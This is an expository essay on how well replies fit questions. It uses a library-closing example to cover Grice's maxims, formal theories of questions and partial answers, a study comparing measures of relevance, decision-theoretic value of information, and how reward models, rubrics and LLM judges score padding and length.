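# Answering the question that was asked: when extra material helps, when it misleads, and how training and evaluation treat it

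## What is the difference between an answer, an over-answer and a non-answer?

Answer congruence is the degree to which a reply fits its question. A congruent reply settles the question, serves the asker's purpose, and adds little else. Philosophers and linguists came to the subject by studying how much a speaker in ordinary conversation ought to say, and what hearers conclude when a speaker says more or less. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now also have a practical interest in it, because these programs can produce replies of almost any length and developers need a way to decide which are better.

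Suppose Ada asks, "Does the library close at six today?" She plans to return a book after work and will get there at 5:30. The library closes at five. Here are five true replies she might get.

The shortest is "No." Taken as a reply to her exact words, this is a complete answer: the question leaves two possibilities open, and now only one remains. Ada still can't act on it. A library that closes at seven doesn't close at six either, and in that case she has plenty of time, whereas with a five o'clock closing she will find the doors locked. The bare "No" is compatible with both. (The trouble arises only on this side. Had the library really closed at six, "Yes" would have been all she needed.)

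"No, it closes at five" is the good reply. The closing time is more than Ada strictly asked for, but it is the part she can use. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, by the psychologist Herbert Clark (1979), describes how a question can carry two requests. Someone who asks "Do you know the time?" literally asks whether you know it and indirectly asks for the time. "Yes, I do, it's six" responds to both requests, and "It's six" responds only to the indirect one. Ada's question is a less conventional case, since people sometimes want to know only whether a place closes at six. But most people who ask about a closing time want to know when they can go, so an answerer who assumes this will seldom be wrong.

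Suppose the answerer writes "No, it closes at five" and carries on for a page, with the opening hours for every day of the week, the holiday timetable and the scale of fines for late books. This is an over-answer, a reply that contains the answer together with padding. Padding is material that neither helps settle the question nor serves the asker's purpose. "It closes at five" goes beyond what the question literally required, but it isn't padding, because it serves Ada's purpose. Some of the page may not be padding either. If she can't reach the library by five, she may well want tomorrow's hours. But the holiday timetable is no use to her on any reasonable guess about what she is doing, and she has to read past it or decide to stop reading.

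The term also has an older, more favorable sense. In *Over-Answering Yes-No Questions*, Wahlster, Marburger and colleagues (1983) describe a program they built to let people question an image-understanding system in ordinary language. They wanted it to add information when a yes-no question really stood for a "what" or "which" question, and had it weigh informativeness against simplicity when doing so. "No, it closes at five" would count as a successful over-answer in their sense, but not as an over-answer in the narrower sense, which requires padding.

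"They are short-staffed today" is an indirect reply. It suggests that the library might close early, but Ada can't tell whether that means five or a quarter to six, so she still doesn't know whether to go. The reply is reasonable if the answerer has no better information, but poor if they know that the library closes at five.

Finally, the answerer might write a fluent paragraph on how libraries set their hours, covering budgets, staff rotas and surveys of when people visit. The paragraph is on the right topic and uses many of the same words as the question, but it doesn't tell Ada when the library closes today. This is a non-answer, a reply that leaves the question as open as it was, however much it contains. The same paragraph would be a good answer to "How do libraries decide when to close?", so whether a reply is a non-answer depends on the question. Length doesn't make a reply a non-answer,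 since the page on hours and fines gives Ada the closing time in its first line and she can stop reading there.

### Grice's maxims

Ada finds "They are short-staffed today" useful only because she assumes that the answerer is trying to help. The philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of conversation on that assumption in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He observed that people talking to each other usually share some purpose, or at least a direction that both accept. His cooperative principle is that each should contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the conversation. Grice mainly wanted the principle to explain how hearers understand more than speakers put into words.

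Grice sorted the more specific expectations into four categories, borrowing their names from Kant. Quality covers truth and evidence, and Manner covers clarity, brevity and order. Quantity has two maxims: be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and don't be more informative than that. Relation has one, "Be relevant." He gave everyday parallels for Quantity and Relation. Someone repairing a car who needs four screws wants a helper to pass four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake has no use for a good book, or even for an oven cloth, though the cloth might be welcome later.

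The bare "No" gives too little information to satisfy Grice's first maxim of Quantity, provided that Ada's errand counts among the purposes of the exchange. The page on hours and fines breaks the second maxim of Quantity by giving more information than she needs. The paragraph on how libraries set their hours breaks the maxim of Relation because it isn't relevant to her question, though she might enjoy it another day. "It is not the case that six is the hour at which the library closes today, that hour being five" contains no surplus information, but it breaks the maxim of Manner because it uses too many words.

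Grice was not sure that the second maxim of Quantity belonged on his list. One could object, he wrote, that surplus information is "merely a waste of time" and doesn't offend against cooperation. He replied that it may confuse people by raising side issues, and that it may also mislead them, because hearers suppose the speaker had some particular point in providing it. Later researchers have run experiments to see whether readers are misled in this second way. Ada, reading about fines, may reasonably wonder whether her book is already overdue or whether the library refuses late returns at the desk. She may come away with a false belief even though everything she read was true, because she assumed the answerer had a reason for writing each sentence.

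He gives a related example of over-informative reassurance, in which someone wants to know whether something is true and the speaker replies that it is, that it is certainly true, and that the evidence is such-and-such. If the hearer thinks the speaker is just running on, they may begin to doubt the speaker's certainty. If they think the extra material is deliberate, it indirectly conveys that the matter is controversial. So "No, it closes at five, that's definite, I checked the sign and the website" could leave Ada less sure of the closing time than the plain version would.

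Grice gave another reason to doubt the maxim. "Be relevant" might already cover the same cases, since information beyond what the exchange requires is presumably irrelevant to it. I don't think the choice between the two maxims matters much for Ada. Under either one, whether the page of fines belongs in the answer depends on what the exchange requires, and someone still has to say what that is. Grice admitted that he found the questions raised by "Be relevant" exceedingly difficult and left them for later work. Other theorists have since tried to define relevance precisely by treating a question as a division of the possible states of the world.

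When a reply appears to break a maxim, the hearer looks for an assumption under which the speaker is still cooperating. Grice called what the speaker conveys this way an implicature. In his best-known example, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage was open, or at least might be, so the driver takes that to be part of the message. Ada similarly takes the staffing remark to mean that short staffing could affect closing time. In another of Grice's cases, a man planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives, and his companion replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The man needs a more specific answer, and a cooperative speaker who knew the town would have named it, so he concludes that his companion doesn't know it. By the same reasoning, Ada may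 conclude that the answerer doesn't know the closing time. If she does, and the answerer knows it, the remark has misled her.

Even a reply that avoids the question can convey something. Grice imagined a teacher who writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job, and who mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher must know more than this and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. The reader can infer this only if they believe the teacher withheld other facts on purpose.

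Grice also considered how much speakers should say when they don't know the hearer's purpose. He remarked that people often give information as they give money, without knowing what the recipient will do with it. He suggested including a detail if it is likely to let the hearer answer a wide range of further questions without help. The closing time meets this test much better than the scale of fines, which answers very few. Knowing that closing time is five, Ada can work out whether to go at 5:30, whether leaving work early would help, and whether a colleague who finishes at four could take the book.

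### How developers score a model's replies

Grice's first explanation of why a hearer may assume that a speaker is cooperating was that people learn these habits in childhood and don't lose them. He called this explanation dull but adequate at a certain level, and he hoped to show that the habits are also rational, though he wasn't certain he could. For a language model, the corresponding explanation has to involve training. Whether a model stops after "No, it closes at five" or goes on to mention the fines depends a good deal on how its developers scored replies during training.

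A common method starts from human comparisons. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers take a model that can already reply to questions, collect two of its replies to the same prompt, and ask a person which is better. They ask for a comparison because scores that people assign directly tend to be inconsistent, a problem that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also describes. They then train a reward model, usually a second language model adapted to output a single number for any reply, so that the numbers predict the choices. In the standard version, the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

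$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The reward model then scores the language model's replies in place of people, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose a labeler compares "No, it closes at five" with a page-long version. The comparison records which one the labeler picked but not why, and the labeler, unlike the person asking, doesn't have a book to return.

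Developers can also write down in advance what a good reply should contain. A rubric, in the sense that Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, take over from educational measurement, is a set of explicit criteria that a grader can check one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such checklists into a training score, or rubric reward. Each prompt has its own list of 7 to 20 items, which a language model drafts with a reference answer in front of it. Each item $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of items met:

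$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In one version, Gunjal and colleagues give an essential item a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. A much shorter list, invented here for Ada's question, might have one essential item (the reply makes clear that the library does not close at six), one important item (it gives the actual closing time) and one optional item (it gives tomorrow's hours). The weights add up to 2.0, so "No" scores 1.0 out of 2.0, or 0.5. "No, it closes at five" scores 0.85, and the page on hours and fines scores the full 1.0, because it includes tomorrow's hours and nothing on the list concerns fines. A different list would rank the replies differently. One that Lambert reproduces, for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, includes an item on avoiding unnecessary or irrelevant details.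 The method is appealing because it can be used for tasks where a program can't simply check the result, as it can for a sum or a piece of code. The drawback, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, is that the method depends strongly on whatever does the checking.

The checker is usually an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' replies. It receives the question, one or more replies and grading instructions, and it outputs a verdict, often with a short explanation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three common formats. The judge can score a single reply, say from 1 to 10, pick the better of two, or grade a reply against a reference answer, which helps when the judge may not know the facts itself. With a rubric, it can grade each item separately or give one overall rating for the whole list, an alternative that Gunjal and colleagues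 also tried. Developers use these judges both to evaluate finished models and to train new ones, since a judge costs far less than a panel of people. The verdict depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. In a well-known prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert prints in full, the factors to consider include helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, but a few lines later the judge is instructed not to let the length of the replies influence its verdict. A judge comparing "No, it closes at five" with the page on hours and fines would have to follow both instructions, and the prompt doesn't specify whether the fines count as detail or as length.

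## What makes a reply an answer, and how relevant is a partial one?

Whether the scale of fines is useful detail or mere length depends on what Ada's question calls for. Grice left others to work out what a question calls for, and logicians and linguists took up the problem by studying questions themselves. Hamblin (1958), in *Questions*, tried to describe a question as a logical object instead of reducing it to a kind of statement. Most later theories describe the meaning of a question through its answers.

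People can reply to a question with anything, but only some replies are answers. In an example from the logician Wisniewski, someone asks who likes Mary and hears that it's rather cold outside. The asker has to notice that this reply has no bearing on her question before she can look for an implicature. To notice this, she needs some idea, perhaps a fuzzy one, of what would count as an answer.

Suppose Ada knows that the library closes at five, six, seven or eight today but has no idea which. There are then four possible states of the world: 5, 6, 7 and 8. She might ask "When does the library close today?" or, as before, "Does the library close at six today?"

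### Hamblin's set of possible answers

In a 1973 paper, Hamblin proposed that a question sets up a choice among the propositions that count as answers to it. A proposition is what a sentence states about the world, and theorists usually represent it by the set of states in which it is true. "It closes at five" corresponds to {5}, and "It closes before seven" to {5, 6}. The meaning of "When does the library close today?" is a set of four propositions, one for each closing time. The meaning of "Does the library close at six today?" is a set of two, that it closes at six and that it doesn't. On this view, the answerer understands Ada's question if they know the options, even if they can't tell which one is true.

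The theory needs a rule for what counts as a possible answer, and Hamblin gave no general one. Cross and Roelofsen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, give the example of someone asking who is coming to a dinner party. The host could reply that Paul is, that only Paul and Nina are, that some girls from her class are, or that she doesn't know. Hamblin's set of possible answers includes "Paul is coming" but not the other replies, and it isn't clear why.

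Other theorists define an answer differently. Belnap and Steel reserve the term *direct answer* for one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question." On Braun's far more permissive theory, "Someone over three inches tall" is a correct answer to the question of who was president of the United States in 1978. Cross and Roelofsen conclude that ordinary usage doesn't settle what counts as an answer, so each theorist has to define the term.

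### Groenendijk and Stokhof's partition

Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, adopted a stricter rule, under which the possible answers are the complete ones. A complete answer to "Who is coming?" names everyone who is coming and implies that nobody else is. Two states of the world belong together if the same complete answer is true in both. Sorting the states this way produces cells that never overlap and that between them include every state, which mathematicians call a partition. Ada's two questions divide the four states differently:

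- "When does the library close today?" gives {5} | {6} | {7} | {8}.
- "Does the library close at six today?" gives {6} | {5, 7, 8}.

A reply is a complete answer if it leaves only one cell, and a partial answer if it rules out some cells but leaves more than one. Since the two questions have different cells, the same reply can be complete for one and partial for the other.

| Reply | States it leaves | "When does it close?" | "Does it close at six?" |
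|---|---|---|---|
| "At five" | 5 | complete | complete |
| "Not at six" | 5, 7, 8 | partial | complete |
| "After six" | 7, 8 | partial | complete |
| "Before seven" | 5, 6 | partial | rules out neither cell |
| "They are short-staffed" | 5, 6, 7, 8 | rules out no cell | rules out neither cell |

"Before seven" is the odd reply. It is informative because it removes two of the four states, but it leaves one in each cell of the yes-no question, so Ada still can't say yes or no.

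Hamblin's set and the partition look alike here because the library can close only once a day. They differ when several possible answers can be true together. Suppose Ada asks on which evenings, Tuesday or Thursday, the library stays open until eight. Hamblin's set contains two propositions, one for each evening. The partition has four cells: both evenings, only Tuesday, only Thursday, and neither. "It stays open on Tuesday" rules out only two of the four cells, so it is a partial answer, although it is one of Hamblin's possible answers. Each further evening would double the number of cells.

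*Information structure in discourse* (Roberts 2012, in circulation since 1996) combines the two approaches. It takes a set of propositions like Hamblin's as the meaning of the question and uses that set to define answers. A complete answer settles whether each proposition in the set is true, and a partial answer does so for at least one. By this definition a complete answer is also a partial one, but it is handier to keep "partial" for replies that leave several cells open.

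The partition also explains why "No, it closes at five" fits Ada's yes-no question so well. Anyone who knows the complete answer to "When does it close?" can work out the answer to "Does it close at six?", but not the other way round. Groenendijk and Stokhof treat this as a kind of implication between questions. One question implies another when each cell of the first lies inside a cell of the second, as {5} lies inside {5, 7, 8}. The reply answers the more demanding question, so it also answers the literal one.

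Their paper starts from the idea that a question signals a gap in the asker's information, and that an answer is an attempt to fill it. So whether a reply is an answer depends on what the asker already knows. Suppose Ada has seen the winter timetable and knows that the library closes at either five or six. Call this information set $J$, so $J = \{5, 6\}$. To find the partition that a question makes on $J$, keep the part of each cell that lies inside $J$ and discard any cell with nothing left:

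$$J/Q = \{X \cap J : X \text{ is a cell of } Q \text{ and } X \cap J \neq \varnothing\}$$

Both of Ada's questions now give {5} | {6}. The bare "No" removes {6}, so she learns exactly when the library closes. In general, a reply gives an answer if, once she adds it to what she knows, all the states she still considers possible lie in one cell.

This is also how Groenendijk and Stokhof account for answers that describe something instead of naming it. "It closes when the post office does" is a complete answer only for someone who knows the post office's hours. Its meaning alone doesn't make it equivalent to "It closes at five." Groenendijk and Stokhof also distinguish having an answer from knowing one. If Ada is convinced that the library closes at seven, she has a false answer. If she is convinced that it closes at five because she misread a sign for another branch, she has a true answer but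 doesn't know when the library closes.

### When one true instance is enough

Someone who asks "Where can I buy a paper?" usually needs only one place, not a list of every newsagent in town. If both the kiosk and the station shop sell papers, "At the kiosk" leaves open whether the station shop does too. It is therefore a partial answer under the partition, but the asker can still go and buy a paper. Linguists call this a mention-some reading, as opposed to a mention-all reading, which requires the whole list. Moyer and Syrett (2018) give the example of a tourist, in town for a day, who asks where to find coffee and needs only one café. A wholesaler planning deliveries could ask the same question and need every café, so the right reading depends on the asker's goals.

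Ada's errand shows the same effect. Suppose she asks, "What time after work could I bring the book back?" and she could go at half past five, half past six or half past seven. "Half past five" is a true answer whether the library closes at six, seven or eight, so it doesn't tell her which of the later times would also work. But she needs only one time. A complete list would answer a question about the library's hours that she had no reason to ask.

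For other questions, hearers do expect the whole list. If Ada asks on which evenings the library stays open late and hears only "Tuesday", she will probably conclude that it closes early on Thursday. Westera, in *Where the air is thin, but the view so much clearer*, wants to explain such conclusions by reasoning about the speaker. He argues that the partition leaves this reasoning nothing to explain, because it makes the demand for a complete list part of the question's meaning. He proposes taking the positive answers, such as "John came", as the question's meaning instead, which is a return to something close to Hamblin's set.

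In inquisitive semantics, a framework that several of Groenendijk's later collaborators helped to build, a proposition counts as an answer if it resolves the issue that the question raises. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* (Ciardelli 2017) identifies a question's meaning with the conditions under which it is resolved. Anything that implies a resolving proposition also resolves the issue, so a question's meaning is a set of propositions that includes every stronger version of its members. These propositions can overlap, unlike the cells of a partition. For "If the library closes after six, will it be at seven?", the weakest "yes" is true in states 5, 6 and 7, and the weakest "no" in states 5, 6 and 8. Both are true in 5 and 6, so no partition has both as cells. "At the kiosk" and "At the station shop" also overlap, in the states where both places sell papers. Inquisitive semantics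 can represent these questions as well as every question that a partition can represent.

An over-answer such as "It closes at five, and the fine is twenty pence a day" implies "It closes at five," so by the rule about stronger versions it resolves the question just as well. It also resolves the question under the partition definition, because adding facts about fines still leaves one cell. Of the definitions so far, only Belnap and Steel's "just completely" would exclude the fines.

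### Which word carries the stress

Linguists already use the term "question-answer congruence" for something much narrower than answer congruence in the sense of overall fit. English speakers mark it with stress. The natural reply to "When does the library close?" is "The library closes at FIVE." "The LIBRARY closes at five" has the same words and is true in the same circumstances, but it sounds like a reply to "What closes at five?"

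Roberts, building on work by Rooth and von Stechow, derives this by replacing the stressed phrase in the reply with a blank and filling the blank in every suitable way. "The library closes at FIVE" then produces the propositions that the library closes at five, that it closes at six, and so on. "The LIBRARY closes at five" produces the propositions that the library closes at five, that the post office does, and so on. The reply is congruent if this set matches the question's set of alternatives. The reply itself doesn't have to be in the set. "Mary invited NOBODY" is congruent to "Who did Mary invite?", since putting different people in the blank gives the right alternatives, even though the reply makes all of them false. "MARY invited nobody" isn't congruent to that question.

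Stress can also show which question the speaker is answering. Ada asked whether the library closes at six. In the reply "No, it closes at FIVE," the first word answers her question, and the stress on "FIVE" shows that the rest answers the question of when the library closes. Roberts argues that hearers use stress in this way to work out questions that nobody has asked aloud.

A reply can pass the linguist's test and still fit the question badly. "The library closes at FIVE" passes even if the library closes at seven or Ada doesn't care when it closes. Congruence in the wider sense also depends on the asker's purpose and any padding. It has to apply to whole replies, including written ones, where the reader can't hear stress.

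### Roberts's definition of relevance

Roberts treats conversation as a cooperative game in which the speakers try to establish how things are. They ask questions to choose what to find out, and make assertions to choose among the possible answers. They keep a stack of the questions they have accepted but not yet answered, and the top one is the question under discussion. They add a question only if its answer would help with the questions beneath it, and remove it once they have answered it or found that they can't.

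Ada's stack might have "Can I return the book after work?" at the bottom and "Does the library close at six?" on top. Settling the lower question can make the upper one pointless. If Ada learns that the library door has a returns slot, she no longer needs to know when the library closes. In Roberts's example, two people are discussing which kinds of seafood John will eat, and one asks whether he is allergic to clams. If they learn that John keeps kosher, whether he is allergic no longer matters to their discussion.

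Roberts uses the stack to define relevance. An assertion is relevant if it at least partially answers the question under discussion, and a question is relevant if it belongs to a strategy for answering that question. This turns Grice's "Be relevant" into a test we can apply. If Ada has asked when the library closes, the paragraph on how libraries set their hours fails because it leaves all four closing times open, however informative it is about libraries. "It closes before seven" passes because it is a partial answer.

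Yes-no questions are a problem for Roberts's definition. They have only two cells, so a reply that rules out one of them settles the question, and only complete answers count as relevant assertions. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* (Warstadt, Agha and Franke, 2026) repeats a counterexample that Agha and Warstadt published in 2020. Someone asks "Is the picnic canceled?" and is told "If it rains." The reply leaves both possibilities open, so the definition makes it irrelevant, although nobody would hear it that way. For the same reason, the definition makes "They are short-staffed today" irrelevant when Ada asks about six o'clock.

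The fix is to treat relevance as a matter of degree. A reply can then be relevant by making one cell more probable and another less, even if it eliminates neither. "If it rains" may greatly change the beliefs of someone who has just seen the forecast. "They are short-staffed" doesn't rule out a six o'clock closing, but it gives Ada more reason to doubt it. Warstadt and colleagues call this kind of relevance epistemic, meaning that it concerns the asker's beliefs about the question. They leave aside whether the reply helps the asker decide what to do.

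### Four ways to measure a change in belief

Let $p$ be the probability the asker assigns to "yes" before the reply, and $q$ the probability afterwards. If Ada thinks the four closing times are equally likely, she starts with a probability of 0.25 that the library closes at six. Suppose the remark about staffing lowers it to 0.10.

The simplest measure is the size of the change, $|p - q|$, which is 0.15 here. Another is the change in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

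$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when yes and no are equally likely, and it is 0 when the asker is certain. Ada's entropy falls from 0.81 to 0.47 bits, a change of 0.34. Warstadt and colleagues ignore the direction of the change, because a reply that reduces someone's unfounded confidence can be relevant too.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the beliefs themselves. It measures how much extra surprise someone should expect on average if they went on using the old probabilities when the new ones were right:

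$$\mathrm{KL} = q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

For Ada this is about 0.10 bits.

The last measure starts from the Bayes factor, which statisticians use to express the strength of evidence. It is the probability of getting this reply if the true answer is "yes", divided by the probability of getting it if the true answer is "no". By Bayes' theorem it is also the number by which the reply multiplies the odds of "yes":

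$$\mathrm{BF} = \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Ada's odds on six o'clock go from 1/3 to 1/9, so the Bayes factor is 1/3. In other words, she treats the remark as three times as likely on a day when the library closes at some other time. A factor of 3 would be equally strong evidence in the other direction. To treat the two alike, Warstadt and colleagues take the size of the logarithm of the Bayes factor, and then compress it to a scale from 0 to 1 with the function $1 - r^{-x}$. If $r$ is also the base of the logarithm, the result simplifies to

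$$U = 1 - \min\left(\mathrm{BF}, \frac{1}{\mathrm{BF}}\right)$$

The utility of the staffing remark is therefore 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Utility ranges from 0, for a reply that changes nothing, to 1, for a reply that leaves the asker certain.

The measures can give very different results. Suppose Ada thinks the probability that the library closes at six is 0.1, and a librarian's remark raises it to 0.9. She has almost completely changed her mind, but she is exactly as uncertain as before, so the change in entropy is zero. Her odds have gone from 1/9 to 9, which makes the Bayes factor 81 and the utility 1 − 1/81, or about 0.99.

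KL divergence has a different quirk, because it depends on the order of the beliefs. Moving from 0.5 to 0.99 gives 0.92 bits, while moving from 0.99 to 0.5 gives 2.33. A reply that nearly settles the question therefore scores lower than one that makes it uncertain again. The Bayes factor utility is 0.99 in both cases.

### Which measure matches people's judgments

Warstadt and colleagues recruited 279 people online and analyzed the responses of 220. They excluded 12 who failed attention checks, 32 who did poorly on simple reasoning problems, and 15 whose beliefs changed too little in response to the replies. The study used 12 short scenes, each with a question and a reply. In one, the participant is a burglar who has been watching a house and asks an accomplice whether anyone is inside.

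The researchers varied the scene to give participants different initial expectations. In one version the family seems to have left for vacation, and in another they usually watch television at this hour. They also varied the strength of the reply. "The whole family is inside the house" settles the question, "I heard voices coming from inside" is strong evidence, and "There's a light on" is weak evidence. Similar replies indicated that the house was empty. The non-answer was "The house has two entrances."

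Each participant worked through ten vignettes. Before seeing the reply, they used a slider to estimate how likely a "yes" was and rated their commitment to that estimate on a seven-point scale. After reading the reply, they did both again, then rated its relevance with another slider. The researchers could therefore compare each relevance rating with the change in that same person's beliefs, so differences between people in how they trusted the speaker or used the slider mattered less.

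Relevance ratings rose with the strength of the reply, from non-answers to weak evidence, strong evidence and complete answers. To compare the measures, the researchers fitted a statistical model for each and checked how well it predicted held-out ratings. In the table, a higher (less negative) fit is better. The middle columns use the formulas above, before the rescaling that Warstadt and colleagues applied to entropy and KL divergence.

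| Measure | 0.25 to 0.10 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Fit to individual ratings | Correlation with average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability change | 0.15 | 0.80 | −891 | 0.61 |
| Entropy change (bits) | 0.34 | 0 | −734 | 0.89 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 0.10 | 2.54 | −750 | 0.82 |
| Bayes factor utility | 0.67 | 0.99 | −531 | 0.89 |

The Bayes factor utility predicted individual ratings best. It beat the runner-up, a version of KL divergence that also used the commitment ratings, by about 201 points, with a standard error of 21. But entropy change does almost as well in the last column, where the researchers averaged beliefs and ratings for each item before comparing them. So the evidence for the Bayes factor comes mainly from how individual people responded to individual replies.

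It succeeds partly because it gives the maximum utility to any reply that leaves the asker certain, even if they were nearly certain already. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of a phone call confirming that you have won the Nobel Prize. If you were expecting it, the call hardly changes your probability, but it is plainly relevant. The other measures give such a call a low score. All the measures tend to overrate replies that take someone from near-certainty to an even chance, though the Bayes factor does so less. People seem to save their highest ratings for replies that settle the question.

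Commitment also mattered. Suppose Jones has seen three apples drawn from a barrel, two red and one green, and then sees twenty more in about the same proportion. Jones's best guess about the next apple stays about the same, but Jones now has much more evidence for it. Warstadt and colleagues represented commitment with a probability distribution over the possible estimates, which narrows as commitment grows. Adding a measure of commitment improved the predictions of every measure they tested it with, and the best combination used a Bayes-factor measure for both the estimate and the commitment. "I checked the sign" could be relevant to Ada in this way, by making her surer of an estimate she already had.

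Asking people about their beliefs just before asking about relevance might have influenced their ratings, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which 151 recruits rated only relevance. Ratings were more spread out and often lower, and every measure fitted them less well. The correlation for the Bayes factor utility fell from 0.89 to 0.77, level with entropy change. But the ranking of the measures barely changed. The experiments aren't cleanly comparable, because the second was more than a year later and the researchers had to relax their rules for excluding people.

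The formula covers only yes-no questions. For a question with more alternatives, Warstadt and colleagues suggest computing the utility separately for each alternative and averaging them, weighted by the probabilities after the reply. They haven't tested this version on people, but it gives sensible results for "When does the library close today?" If the four times start out equally likely, the bare "No, not at six" leaves three of them at 1/3 each. Each has a Bayes factor of 1.5, so the utility is 0.33. "It closes at five" has a utility of 1. The utility of the staffing remark can be anywhere between these two values. If the remark leads Ada to assign a probability of 0.7 to five o'clock and 0.1 to each of the other times, its utility is 0.8, well above that of the "No". That seems right, since she can now make a good guess at the closing time.

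### Relevance without a change in belief

The change in belief doesn't explain some of the relevance ratings. In one vignette, an office worker asks whether there is any cake left, and a colleague says, "The cake box is still on the counter in the kitchen." One participant's probability for "yes" rose only from 0.63 to 0.76, which gives a utility of 0.46, but the participant rated the reply's relevance at 0.84. In another vignette, someone asks whether the new employee, Joe, is married, and the reply is "He's single." One participant's probability for "yes" fell from 0.74 to 0.25, evidently because they didn't completely trust the speaker, but they rated the reply's relevance at 0.99. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that these participants rated how useful the reply would be from a reliable speaker.

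A reply can seem relevant even when it barely changes what the listener believes. A guest asks whether a wedding ceremony will take place outdoors and hears that "There are supposed to be 100 guests." One participant's estimate of the probability that it would be outdoors went from 0.81 to 0.80, a utility of 0.06, but they rated the reply's relevance at 0.45. A hundred guests might be too many for the beach or too many for the room indoors. The participant may have assumed that the speaker knew which, and so rated the reply as relevant without being able to tell which answer it supported.

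People also paid less attention to their starting beliefs than the measures predict. A reply that contradicted the scene changed their beliefs more than one that confirmed it, but they didn't generally rate it as more relevant. Perhaps they were judging how useful the reply would be to askers in general. Warstadt and colleagues list other possible influences, such as the asker's wider goals, a preference for one answer over the other, and a suspicion that the speaker is holding something back. These explanations are guesses made after seeing the data, and nobody asked the participants for their reasons.

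### No charge for padding

All of these measures depend only on the asker's beliefs before and after the reply. If Ada reads that the library closes at five and then a page on holiday hours and fines, she ends up with the same belief about closing time as if she had read only the first sentence, so both replies have a utility of 1. A bare "No" also has a utility of 1 for her yes-no question, but only 0.33 if she instead asks "When does the library close today?" The page and the single sentence still have equal utility for that question. Utility doesn't depend on truth either, so a false "It closes at seven" also has a utility of 1 if she believes it completely.

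The experiment couldn't have revealed a penalty for padding, because the replies were typically a single sentence. Other theories of communication do count the effort of reading. In Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory, relevance rises with what the hearer gains from an utterance and falls with the effort of processing it, but they give no way to quantify either. The Rational Speech Acts framework, a family of mathematical models of how speakers choose their words, defines the value of an utterance as the logarithm of the probability that the listener then gives to the true state of the world, minus a cost for the utterance. Warstadt and colleagues mention the cost term and set it aside.

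Suppose each word lowers a reply's value by 0.01 and the library really closes at five. The bare "No" leaves Ada with a probability of 1/3 for five o'clock, so it loses 1.10 for the missing information and 0.01 for the word, for a value of −1.11. "No, it closes at five" leaves nothing out and has a value of −0.05. A 300-word page that includes the closing time has a value of −3.00, which is lower than that of the bare "No". If each word lowered the value by only 0.001, the page would have a value of −0.30, well above the "No" but still below the five-word reply.

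## When does information nobody asked for help the asker?

A penalty on every word makes a long page worth less than a short reply, but it doesn't separate the closing time from the scale of fines, since each takes only a few words. The difference is that Ada would act only on the closing time. According to the semanticist van Rooy (2003), people ask questions to get information that might help them resolve a particular decision problem. A decision problem consists of a person's options, how good the outcome of each option would be in each possible state of the world, and how likely the person thinks each state is. A piece of information is worth the amount it adds to the expected value of the person's choice.

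### What each reply is worth to Ada

Suppose Ada can return her library book now or after work at 5:30. Going now is worth 6 to her because it interrupts her day. Going at 5:30 is worth 10 if the library is open and 0 if it is shut. She thinks the library is equally likely to close at five, six, seven or eight, so it has a 75% chance of being open at 5:30, and going then has an expected value of 7.5. If nobody tells her anything, she will go at 5:30.

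Ada asks whether the library closes at six. If she hears only "No", the closing time could still be five, seven or eight, and the library is open at 5:30 in two of those three cases. Her expected payoff from waiting until 5:30 is then 6.67, which still beats the 6 she would get by going now. She keeps to her plan and finds the door shut, because the library closes at five. If she had heard "No, it closes at five", she would have gone right away and got 6.

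It is tempting to measure the value of a reply by subtracting Ada's old expected payoff from her new one. For "No, it closes at five" that gives 6 − 7.5, or −1.5, as if the reply had harmed her. But the subtraction only shows that she has had bad news. To see what the news is worth, we should compare her new choice with the one she would have made without it, and judge both by what she now knows. Let $a_0$ be the option she would have chosen before the reply $r$, and let $EU(a \mid r)$ be the expected payoff of option $a$ once she has heard it:

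$$\text{value}(r) = \max_a EU(a \mid r) - EU(a_0 \mid r)$$

| Reply | Chance the library is shut at 5:30 | Expected payoff of going later | Ada goes | Value of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.33 | 6.67 | later | 0 |
| "They are short-staffed today" | 0.70 | 3 | now | 3 |
| "No, it closes at five" | 1 | 0 | now | 6 |
| "No, it closes at seven" | 0 | 10 | later | 0 |

The 0.70 is an assumption about how strongly Ada takes the hint. She changes her plan only if the chance of finding the library shut rises above 0.4, and the bare "No" raises it from 0.25 to 0.33. So the "No" is worth nothing to her, even though it completely answers her literal question, while the vague remark about staffing is worth 3. A measure based only on her beliefs about six o'clock would rank the "No" above the remark.

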